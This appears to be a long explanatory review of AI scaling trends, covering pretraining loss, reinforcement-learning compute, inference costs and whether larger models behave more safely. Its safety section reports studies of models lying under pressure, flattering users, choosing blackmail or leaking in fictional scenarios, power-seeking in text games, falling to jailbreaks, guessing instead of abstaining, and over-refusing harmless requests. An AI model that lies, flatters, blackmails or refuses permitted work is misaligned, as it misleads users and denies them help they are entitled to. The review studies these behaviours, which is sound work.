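GPT-4.5 was less impressive as a product. Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5*, argued that it showed both the power and the limits of pretrained models. His title jokingly refers to GPT-4.5 as the big scale-up that people had expected to be called GPT-5. He recalls that after GPT-4, many people believed a much larger model would be much more capable. GPT-4.5 had a much better base than OpenAI's other models of the time, but smaller models with more post-training for reasoning soon outperformed it on difficult tasks. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than GPT-4.5, even though their base models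 predict OpenAI's code about equally well.

GPT-4.5 is good evidence that more pretraining compute still lowered loss in 2025. It is also good evidence that OpenAI could, at the time, get more useful abilities per dollar by spending on something other than pretraining. People who took GPT-4.5 as a sign that pretraining had reached its limit conflated these two findings.

### Why did progress speed up?

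OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall in 2026 to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a fuller version of the same explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. gw writes that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model internally named Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time for another, larger run. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems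 with large runs, applied two years of accumulated research and then used computing capacity it could not previously exploit. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

A rough calculation supports part of this. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) estimated that the compute used in leading training runs was growing about 3.5-fold a year, with spending growing 2.6-fold and the computation each dollar buys growing 1.35-fold. Under the Chinchilla law, in which a hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable part of the loss, a year of such growth removes about 17% of that part. For that to lower the score by 0.156, the removable part would have to be about 0.91. That was GPT-4's entire score, so the irreducible loss would be zero, which is impossible for real code. Unless loss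 on OpenAI's code responds to scale much more strongly than Chinchilla's did, ordinary growth in compute can't explain the new slope, so either OpenAI's compute jumped by more than usual or its methods improved a good deal. gw's account includes both.

Automation probably had little to do with the start of the acceleration. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed only 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that would take four to eight. Models released around then were developed earlier, with weaker agents. By October, the rates had at least doubled, to 46% and 35%. Even then, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

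METR, by contrast, credits AI with most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace. The doubling is a rough estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) The two findings can both be right, because METR studied a different company and measured overall capability, which includes post-training.

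If the steep slope comes from a stock of unused research and idle computing capacity, progress should slow towards the longer average once that stock runs out. If AI systems are doing more of the research, the slope could stay as steep or get steeper. The scores published so far fit both explanations, but OpenAI's next few base models should help to separate them. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute along the bottom, which would also help. A jump in compute would then look like an ordinary step along a scaling curve, while better methods would show up as a lower loss for the same compute.

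### Could it be a measurement error?

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. The measurement could distort the curve in several ways, not all in the same direction.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could have hidden some real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published scores correct for this. Longer tokens would raise the loss per token. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, a difference of more than two years of progress at METR's slower pace. The switch would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, this time to one with shorter tokens.

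Bits per byte, the unit that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman favours, corrects for this. If the old tokens average 3.8 bytes and the new ones 4, then a loss of 0.91 per old token and a loss of 0.96 per new token both come to about 0.35 bits per byte. Any model that predicts text can also compress it. An uncompressed byte takes eight bits, so a model at 0.35 could in principle shrink the text to about 4% of its original size. OpenAI means this when it describes pretraining as building a compressor.

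Bits per byte does not correct for unrepresentative test text, and OpenAI says its held-out dataset is small. Since every model is tested on the same text, an unlucky choice should affect the level of the scores more than the differences between them. I worry more about the text being code.

Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. Raising the share of code would improve a model's score on this test even if the model got no better at anything else. A snapshot of recent code would also favour recent models, because they were trained on more public code written with the same tools. Both effects would exaggerate the improvement in 2026, but they probably don't explain all of it, because the models also became much better at mathematics.

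### How much room is left?

OpenAI doesn't know the irreducible loss of its code, so nobody can say how close 0.76 is to the limit. The table shows how much this matters, assuming that methods stay the same. It uses the Chinchilla rule that a hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable loss, and Redwood Research's estimate that compute grows 3.5-fold a year.

| If the irreducible loss is | Removable loss left at 0.76 | Extra compute to reach 0.70 | Years at 3.5-fold growth |
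|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 2.5 times | 0.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 6 times | 1.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 23 times | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 190 times | 4.2 |

Chinchilla's developers fitted that rule to general text, so these are illustrations, not forecasts. Better methods would shorten every row. Still, the same step of 0.06 could be routine or enormously expensive, depending on a number that OpenAI has not been able to measure. A slowdown in the score could mean either that research had stalled or that the models were running out of predictable structure to learn in this particular text.

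### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft offers the only direct comparison with another developer. Suleyman said MAI-2 Base, at 0.819, was "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, he had told employees that Microsoft's base model was stronger than OpenAI's and had needed a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. Outsiders can't check the second claim because OpenAI has not published its own figure.

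Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained its model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, or about 0.6 million chip-days. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 imply at least 3.6 million chip-days on older H100 chips. Even if each GB200 did the work of three H100s, Microsoft's run was about half the size of the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5. Yet it produced a base model comparable to one that OpenAI released more than a year after GPT-4.5. Better methods and data must therefore have contributed a good deal to recent progress in pretraining. A newcomer might struggle to repeat the result, however, since Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032.

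Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, ten days before its quiet period ended. Loss falls over time on that curve too, so the continued improvement in pretraining is not limited to OpenAI's test. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

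## What do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add?

OpenAI's base models barely improved at predicting code between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but its products became far more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the progress of those years almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series shared one base model, GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning taught these models to reason at length, and customers paid for the extra computation with each use. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning still bring gains, but reinforcement learning cannot keep growing as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025.

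### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the procedure in unusual detail. The group, from Meta and several universities, took a model with 8 billion parameters, trained it briefly on examples of written reasoning, and then repeated four steps thousands of times on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems:

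1. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. In each attempt it can write up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. If it reasons for too long, the program inserts a sentence announcing that time is up.
2. A checker ignores the reasoning, compares the final answer with the known one and scores the attempt +1 or −1.
3. The program subtracts the average score for that problem from the score of each attempt.
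4. It adjusts the parameters to make every token of an above-average attempt more probable and every token of a below-average attempt less probable.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. The average score is −0.5, so each success counts for +1.5 and each failure for −0.5. If only one attempt succeeds, it counts for almost +1.9, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues drop such problems from the batch and permanently retire any problem the model solves at least 90% of the time.

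Habits such as checking a calculation become more common because they appear more often in successful attempts, so nobody has to show the model which steps were good. The method is crude, though, because every token in an attempt gets the same credit, including tokens in useless remarks.

Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 chips did this and the other 16 updated the model. Generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently, so Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, each operation takes twice as much chip time as in pretraining.

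### Why the model improves without predicting text better

A log-perplexity test doesn't let the model write out any reasoning before it predicts each token. OpenAI's published scores are also for base models, so reinforcement learning could not have affected them.

Reasoning helps because a transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations before it writes its next token. If it must answer a long multiplication problem at once, that is all the computation it can use. With 12,288 tokens of reasoning, it can perform about 200 trillion operations and build on its earlier steps. This extra computation can help even if the model's parameters are no better at predicting ordinary text.

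### How performance grows with training

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how performance depends on reinforcement-learning compute. They set aside 1,000 problems, tested the model on them every 100 training steps, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, the model has made 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, so more of the same training after that can add at most the remaining 1%.

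A change to the method can therefore raise the ceiling or only help the model reach it sooner. Calculating the last layer's output more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Most other choices mainly affected speed. When the group removed components one at a time from its final recipe, ScaleRL, the ceiling hardly moved. Replacing the recipe's loss function with an older one mainly slowed learning, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. Repeated runs differed by up to about 0.02 in their ceilings, so smaller differences mean little.

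To test the curve's predictions, the group fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its largest run and extended it to 100,000. The model's performance closely followed the prediction. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, whereas a power law, the usual form for pretraining, would have predicted eventual success on every attempt.

That ceiling is specific to one model and one set of problems. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. Longer reasoning and larger batches also raised the ceiling, though they slowed progress at first. A developer whose model stops improving can change the model, the reasoning length or the batch size, but each change takes compute.

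The 2025 study left open how the ceiling depends on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, which let them control all the data with modest resources. They pretrained small models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. The best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning also grew with total compute, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

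They saw a similar pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. Both experiments are tiny, so the percentages may not carry over to leading models. But the finding that better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more productive favors developers that can afford both.

Reinforcement learning may have no general scaling law. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, studied agents in two video-game environments at Google DeepMind. They could predict performance at up to 100 times the compute, but only after replacing the raw game score with a rating based on which agent did better on the same levels. In one game, the best model size shrank as compute increased over part of the range. They connect this to a known problem in which learning one part of a task interferes with learning another, and argue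 that some environments will have no scaling law.

### Spending more when the model is used

Inference compute can go toward one long chain of reasoning, many parallel attempts, or an agent that works for hours. An agent writes a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, so its compute use adds up over many steps.

The benefit of parallel attempts is the easiest to calculate. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Ten tries use ten times as much compute as one. Unless a checker can recognise a correct solution, the user still has to pick out any right answers from the wrong ones.

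Real attempts usually do worse, because a 10% success rate is an average over problems of very different difficulty. All ten attempts also come from the same model, so they share the same gaps in knowledge.

| How a 10% average might arise | Solved in one try | Solved in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every problem has a 10% chance | 10% | 65% |
| Half have a 20% chance and half have none | 10% | 45% |
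| One in ten is always solved and the rest never | 10% | 10% |

The problems that Khatri and colleagues dropped, on which all 16 attempts got the same score, show that this variation is real.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on the first try without raising its success rate over several tries. In the chess experiments, the share of puzzles solved on the first try kept rising, while for the larger models the share solved at least once in 16 tries stayed nearly flat. Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already give. Shen and colleagues found this on easy puzzles. On hard ones, training also had two effects that the overall 16-try share does not show. It made the model more likely to choose correct moves that it had previously given less than a 5% chance, but it also reinforced some wrong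 moves.

Longer reasoning can also substitute for training compute, but inefficiently. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that reducing training compute by a factor of 10 takes about 25 times the inference compute. Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns, and in every period MIRI examined, performance stopped improving beyond some number of tokens. On hard, long tasks, larger models gained more from each additional token, so a developer can't simply keep a small model and let it reason indefinitely.

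### Ord's case that the gains are expensive

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model very little for the computation it uses. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In pretraining, each token can teach the model at most about 16 bits at first and about 3 bits once it predicts most text well. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the average is about half a bit. For agents that write a million tokens per task, the information per token is another hundred times lower.

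Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about how to finish a valuable task may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a forum comment. Developers can also reward partial success. He suspects the drawback will be narrower progress, with models improving greatly at the tasks developers choose and less at everything else.

The returns to reinforcement learning diminish faster if the information per token keeps falling, which happens when developers move on to longer tasks. Information that is low but constant would not have this effect. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times the compute to learn the same amount, a tenfold increase in compute would still be worth as much as before.

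Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* therefore looks at results, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 fitted this pattern, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

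Ord also separated how much an early reasoning model improved with the same number of tokens from how much it gained by using more. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, he attributes 15 of the 24 percentage points gained to the additional tokens. On a mock AIME, he attributes 45 of 49, though he thinks his straight trend line exaggerates that figure. The two gains aren't fully separate, because reinforcement learning made the longer reasoning useful. The distinction still matters for cost, because users pay for the additional tokens every time, whereas training is a one-time cost to the developer.

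Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against relying on the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and Ord had few points for estimating the slopes. Methods have also improved. ScaleRL's curve rises more than twice as steeply as that of an earlier standard method. With B = 2, quadrupling the compute takes a model from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. This result measures one small model's progress towards a ceiling, so it doesn't refute Ord's figure for OpenAI, but it shows how much the slope depends on what is being trained and measured.

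### Are costs rising faster than the work gets done?

A model may cost more to run only because it is doing a larger task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a model costs $5 to run on a task that a person would do for $100. If its successor costs $50 on a task that a person would do for $1,000, the cost has grown tenfold but is still 5% of the human cost. Developers could repeat that improvement without making AI less competitive with human workers. If the successor costs $500 on the larger task, its cost has risen to 50% of the human cost, and another such step would make it more expensive than a person.

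Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, though it thinks the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably relied partly on the second. Its graphs use invented data to explain the idea, so they are not evidence for this view. Ord accepts much the same test. He writes that if agents complete tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, their cost relative to people stays the same, but he worries that costs have been growing faster than task length.

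Epoch AI points out that a high initial cost may not last. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At a factor of 10, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

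This is a strong answer to the claim that reasoning permanently raises costs, but the newest abilities are still expensive. It may also be too optimistic, since small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

### When progress sped up

The arrival of reasoning models shows up in measures of overall progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of trend to earlier results on four measures and tested how well each trend predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: an index that combines many benchmarks, the length of tasks that models can complete, and a mathematics index. The best description was separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast.

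The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on that kind of task. It also includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so a change could be hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI cannot tell how much of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer reasoning, because developers introduced them together.

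The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a model must be able to practise a task cheaply, as well as have its results checked. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block them if they all kept trying to buy the same thing. Developers can build imitation websites for practice, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have been slower to learn to use computers than to write code.

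### A gain that comes only once

Reinforcement learning could grow so quickly because developers had used almost no compute for it. The table keeps pretraining compute fixed at 1.

| Reinforcement-learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

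The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 9% to total training compute. Ord thinks OpenAI did something like this between o1 and o3, which it previewed three months apart. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as total compute. If that grows 3.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes nearly two years. By Ord's rule, a year of that growth would help about as much as letting the model reason for 1.9 times as long.

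Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had increased reinforcement-learning compute about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. He thought another tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might be affordable, but that further increases would no longer be cheap.

The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to compute. Better methods and training problems can still improve results. A developer can also take chips from other work for a while, since final training runs have been a small part of research budgets. But it can't repeat the rise in reinforcement learning compute from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute. If that rise caused much of the acceleration Epoch AI measured, progress should slow unless another source of improvement replaces it.

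### The balance in 2026

Leading developers do not publish how they divide their training compute, so the evidence comes from a few individual models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that the two were about equal for Grok 4. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has since disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. One specialised coding model can't show that the same is true across the leading laboratories, although *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, treats it as proof.

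*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. That is a good sign of what developers want to buy, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, because pretraining uses a lot of compute and relatively little purchased data.

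The cheap catch-up is therefore probably finished at some developers and nearly finished at others. Ord believed that pretraining had stalled, so he feared that the end of the catch-up would leave longer reasoning as the only way to turn more compute into better results. But OpenAI's pretraining has since improved quickly. If the chess results hold for large models, each better base model will also gain more from reinforcement learning.

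## Do larger models become safer?

People who say that scaling helps safety may mean that a larger model behaves better because it is more capable, or that a developer has to train leading models to study their dangers and influence how others handle them. Greater capability improves some kinds of behaviour, mostly those that depend on knowledge. It doesn't reliably make models more honest or harder to manipulate, and recent models have brought new problems. The second argument is stronger, but it supports access to leading models more than a race to build them.

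### The argument for working at the frontier

Anthropic argued in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* that safety research needs large models. It thought that some of the most serious problems might appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods also need a capable model. For instance, a model has to understand written principles to criticise its own answers against them. Anthropic also expected that, if large models proved dangerous, convincing evidence would have to come from experiments on them.

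Another company at the frontier could speed up the race, however good its intentions, a risk Anthropic acknowledged in the same statement. But it argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying outdated systems, with little influence over the ones that mattered.

That reply works better for research than for competition. Some problems, such as models recognising that they are being tested, hardly arise in weak models, so researchers need strong models to study them. But outsiders can do much of this work on models that other companies have released, and universities and nonprofits produced several of the studies below. Outsiders usually can't examine an unreleased model or change how a developer trains it. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, who could narrow that gap.

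The leading developers are also so close together that a company one step behind would meet most new problems only slightly later. It would lose some influence, because it couldn't do what Anthropic did with Mythos and hold back the most capable model. It is hard to judge whether that influence outweighs the extra pressure that leading puts on rivals, since nobody can observe the same industry without Anthropic.

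### Comparing safety with capability

The claim that scale itself improves behaviour is easier to test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on capability and safety and checked whether the same models did well on both. They combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score captured about 71% of it. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −100% (exactly reversed) to +100% (identical).

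In every row of the table, a positive number means that more capable models behaved more safely.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | +79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | +33% |
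| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite prompts designed to defeat refusal | −28% to −43% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking acts in text adventures | −46% to −53% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |

The capability benchmarks agreed with one another by only 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA tracked capability as closely as an ordinary capability test does. About half of the safety benchmarks also tracked capability closely. A developer could raise its scores on these just by training a larger model, and Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety.

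Broadly, the measures that rise with capability test a model's knowledge, while those that fall test how it tends to behave. A model may correctly label an act as wrong and still take that action in a game. This distinction is only a rough guide, and the choice of formula can decide the result. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across chat models, Brier scores correlated 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure of calibration error that excludes this effect.

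If a benchmark measures something people want, a high correlation means larger models will probably provide more of it without special effort, so safety researchers can work on other problems. But the models compared also differ in their data and post-training, so these correlations can't isolate the effect of size.

Later studies have complicated the answer. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one version of BBQ, often the only bias test in a commercial release, correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other bias tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three separate abilities behind eight safety benchmarks across 134 models. Models that were good at refusing harmful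 requests also tended to refuse harmless ones.

By contrast, *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found a single general factor: models that did well in one category tended to do well in others. The study tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, many with several turns of escalating pressure. One AI judge scored all the answers, which may have made the categories look more alike, although its scores agreed well with people's.

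Their results within model families are more informative about size. Alibaba's Qwen3 passed 53% of scenarios at both 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, and 66% at 235 billion. Mistral's large model passed 43% and its small one 45%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the larger Claude 4.5 Opus both passed 90%. Scores therefore differed more between developers than between models of different sizes from the same developer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous tools, also found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality.

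One result suggests that capability can make behaviour worse. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with better scores on knowledge tests completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (−0.44). This is only a warning sign, because the sample was 21 models and correlations from so few can be unstable. The same group found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, but it disappeared (+0.02) when they looked at 18.

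### Factual errors and guessing

Larger models can recall more facts, but they still make up facts they haven't learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both stages of training.

To avoid false statements, a base model would have to be able to tell plausible true statements from plausible false ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test containing equal numbers of each and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. They prove that

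rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, the two subtracted terms are small, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one and pretraining produces good calibration. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More data and more parameters help with facts that recur, but there will always be rarer ones.

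Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would improve the expected score only when the model was more than 50% confident. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

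OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher if only correct answers count, but if each wrong answer subtracts a point, it scores −51 out of 100 and the newer model scores −4.

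Increasing a model's size reduces some kinds of fabrication more than others. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), the largest programming models went along with theoretically impossible requests 32% of the time, compared with 84% for the smallest. When the request mentioned something plausible that didn't exist, the rates were closer, at 61% for the largest and 88% for the smallest. For invented software packages in two popular programming languages, the largest models still made things up 85% of the time. This makes sense, since a model can reason its way to seeing that a request is impossible, but reasoning won't tell it whether somebody has published a package with a believable name.

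*AA-Omniscience* (2025) also found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about concepts that don't exist, and the largest Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models in the test did substantially worse than mid-sized ones.

Training can change this at any size. According to their developers, all six models in the Arabic-English *Jais 3* (2026) series usually abstain when they can't answer correctly, whereas two of the three frontier models in the comparison nearly always guess. Abstaining too readily is also a fault. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, OpenAI's Astra abstained on 69% of questions and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1%. Astra had the best overall results, but it abstained on 63% of the questions that had a right option. If half the questions had no right option,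 it abstained on about 74% of those, so it was only slightly better than chance at telling which questions to skip.

### Honesty, flattery and attacks

A model can also know the right answer and give a wrong one. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put models in situations, such as drafting a press statement, that rewarded saying something false. They also asked each model neutral questions about the same fact to establish what it consistently treated as true. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the model's answers to the neutral questions. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of +87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty.

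The second figure probably overstates the harm from scale. Under these rules, a model can't lie about a fact if it has no consistent belief about it, so small models score as more honest because they know less. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%, though both were leading models of their time. A gap that large is more likely to come from differences in training than in size.

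Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, got worse with capability in the 2024 tests. The correlation was about the same for base models (−66%) as for chat models (−67%), so post-training to please users can't be the whole explanation. A more capable model may be better at working out which answer the user prefers. These results are old, and current models may follow a different trend.

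Whether a larger model resists attack better depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest was much better protected against an attack that takes a lot of computation, but nearly as vulnerable to one that needs little. Since an attacker can choose the second, the practical gain was small. Reasoning seems to help more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), from OpenAI, found that o1-preview and o1-mini resisted many attacks, though not all, better when they used more computation before answering. It also notes that larger pretraining runs had done little to improve resistance to attack.

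### Inconsistent errors on hard tasks

Safety researchers worry about models that competently pursue the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failures look like that or more like random accidents. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The share of error due to variance is called "error-incoherence". A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1.

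Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 all became more incoherent on questions that took longer reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, the longer half were also more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model behaves less erratically overall. For example, a small model with an error of 0.50, of which 0.20 is variance, has an incoherence of 40%. A larger model with an error of 0.20, of which 0.12 is variance, has an incoherence of 60%, even though its variance and the rest of its error are both smaller.

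Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their main evidence comes from exams and programming tasks with known answers, so it concerns mistakes more than goals. Random mistakes are easier to fix than consistent ones. Combining several attempts reduced incoherence in their experiments, but it can't correct an error that every attempt shares.

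### What got worse in 2025 and 2026

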